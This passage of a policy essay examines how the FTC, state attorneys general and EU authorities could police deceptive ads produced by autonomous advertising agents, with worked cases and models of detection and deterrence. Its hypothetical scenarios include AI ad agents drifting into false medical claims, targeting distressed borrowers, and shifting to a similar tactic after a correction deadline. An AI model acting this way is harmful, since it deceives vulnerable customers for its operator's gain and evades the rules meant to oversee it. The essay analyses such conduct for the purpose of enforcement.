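The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to the Senate in April 2026, describes the agency's priorities, which include fraud, hidden prices, subscriptions that people did not knowingly accept, and the protection of children and older people. The capsule seller fits these priorities well because it makes a false medical claim and many of its customers are probably old. The countdown is a plausible target if enough shops use one. The lender fits only if its ads mislead people, and its money really does arrive in ten minutes.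 By contrast, the cash advance company Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million after the FTC accused it of deceiving customers about how much money they could get and how quickly.

The FTC's current AI cases are also mostly about false claims. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), by a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC continues to sue companies that lie about their AI products but has retreated from cases about what the products can do. In one example, three companies sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's phones and other smart devices. According to the FTC, the companies were actually reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and the service did not listen to any conversations. One company agreed to pay $880,000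 and the other two $25,000 each. None of the cases DiResta reviews concerns a real system that learned to target people harmfully.

### How AMG limited refunds

For about forty years, the FTC obtained most refunds for fraud victims through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court to stop illegal conduct. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this section does not allow courts to order refunds. The FTC has asked Congress to restore that power.

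The agency can still get money in other ways, depending on the type of violation. The Amazon Prime settlement could include $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty because the case also relied on the separate law on online subscriptions, which covers how a company discloses its terms and obtains consent. That law would not obviously cover a false claim that a capsule can replace blood-pressure tablets.

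Where no special law or rule applies, the FTC generally has to win an administrative case first and then ask a court for refunds. The court can order them only if a reasonable person would have known that the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent", even though the FTC does not need to prove intent to show a violation. The clothing shop's countdown would probably meet this standard, since any reasonable person knows that a fake deadline is dishonest. The lender could argue that a truthful ad did not look dishonest. Even if the FTC won the administrative case, the lender might have to change its conduct but not repay anyone.

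### State attorneys general

States can fill part of this gap. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and many of these laws allow refunds and civil penalties. In April 2026, the FTC and Maryland settled a case against Lindsay Automotive Group, a car dealership chain accused of advertising prices far below what it charged. More than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds, and Maryland will administer the refunds and the penalty. The FTC has also worked with Colorado on hidden rental fees, with Nevada on an investment training scheme, and with seven states in a case against Ticketmaster.

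Attorneys general can also act alone. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scam ads, which Meta denies. Such a suit could reveal how the delivery system chose who saw the ads, because the parties to an American lawsuit can demand each other's internal documents. But Section 230 is an obvious defence, and appeals courts disagree about how it applies to algorithms, so the result is hard to predict.

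State enforcement depends on local law and the priorities of an elected official. An autonomous advertising system could replace a tactic within the 60 days Texas allows for corrections, then learn a similar one the following week.

### Examining a campaign agent

An investigation into a campaign agent needs only a few specialists, but they have to start early. First, a lawyer can order the vendor, the advertiser and the platform to keep their test logs, prompts and sales figures. A data analyst then has to match the three sets of records, which probably use different names for the same ad, and a statistician has to separate the effect of the wording from that of the audience. In the lender's case, somebody must also link the borrowers to repayment records.

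Authorities can learn more by running an ad agent than by reading its source code, which would not show that the agent had learned to advertise to people in arrears. The AI Act expressly lets them demand source code and training data only for high-risk systems, and most ad agents are not high-risk. But EU market surveillance law lets authorities obtain a product under a false identity to test it, and the AI Act allows them to do so remotely. An official could therefore pose as a small supplement seller, rent the capsule vendor's agent, give it the same instructions, and reward it with simulated sales.

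One such test would not be enough. Suppose the agent drifts into medical claims in a share $q$ of all campaigns. The chance of seeing this at least once in $n$ independent tests is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 10%, a single test misses the problem nine times in ten, but 29 tests have a 95% chance of finding it. If $q$ is 2%, the official needs 149 tests for the same chance. Running that many is practical when software simulates the customers. The vendor could object that simulated customers reward claims that real ones would ignore, but the official can use the vendor's logs to answer that objection.

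Authorities can hire people with some of these skills. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors, and a draft of the Danish law published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, let independent experts help with technical examinations. It is harder to know which of thousands of advertisers to examine. The pharmacist can report the capsule ad, but the lender's borrowers see only a truthful ad. In a case like the lender's, a tip would most likely come from an employee who has seen the agent's records. The Commission now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work in technology, which may help more in such cases than hiring more inspectors.

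### Do large fines deter companies if nobody pays them?

Defenders of the AI Act can argue that a fine of 7% of turnover changes behaviour even if no authority ever imposes it. On this view, large companies employ lawyers to find such risks, and a vendor would rather add a filter than be the first to be fined. Sceptics reply that companies soon learn to ignore a ban that nobody enforces, especially one this vague. Research on crime mostly supports the sceptics, since it tends to find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

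Each side is right about different campaigns, because the cost of obeying the law varies so much. In the simplest model, a company obeys if

$$p \times F > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a fine, $F$ is its size, and $C$ is what the company gives up by obeying. Suppose the capsule seller's vendor and the lender each have a turnover of 20 million euros, so the maximum fine is 1.4 million. A filter for medical claims might cost the vendor 20,000 euros. It is worth buying if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 1.4%. The lender, by contrast, might earn an extra 300,000 euros a year from distressed borrowers, or 900,000 over three years. It would need to expect a 64% chance of the maximum fine before giving that up, and no authority comes close to catching such a large share of offenders.

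The model leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and the decency of the people in charge, all of which make compliance more likely. It also assumes that a company expects the maximum fine. Meta's internal documents, as Reuters described them in 2025, suggest that companies expect less. Meta expected penalties of up to 1 billion dollars over scam ads, but was earning about 3.5 billion every six months from the ads that carried the most legal risk. A fine of 7% of its 2024 revenue would be about 11 billion dollars, more than ten times what Meta expected to pay, so the prospect of one can have had little influence on its decisions.

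A fine may frighten managers, but it changes an advertising system's behaviour only if someone writes a rule the software must follow. The clothing shop's owner, who ticked a box during setup, has probably never heard of Article 5 and would not know how to write such a rule. The platform could block false countdowns for every shop that uses its assistant, so one well-chosen case against a platform would probably prevent more deception than many small fines on shops.
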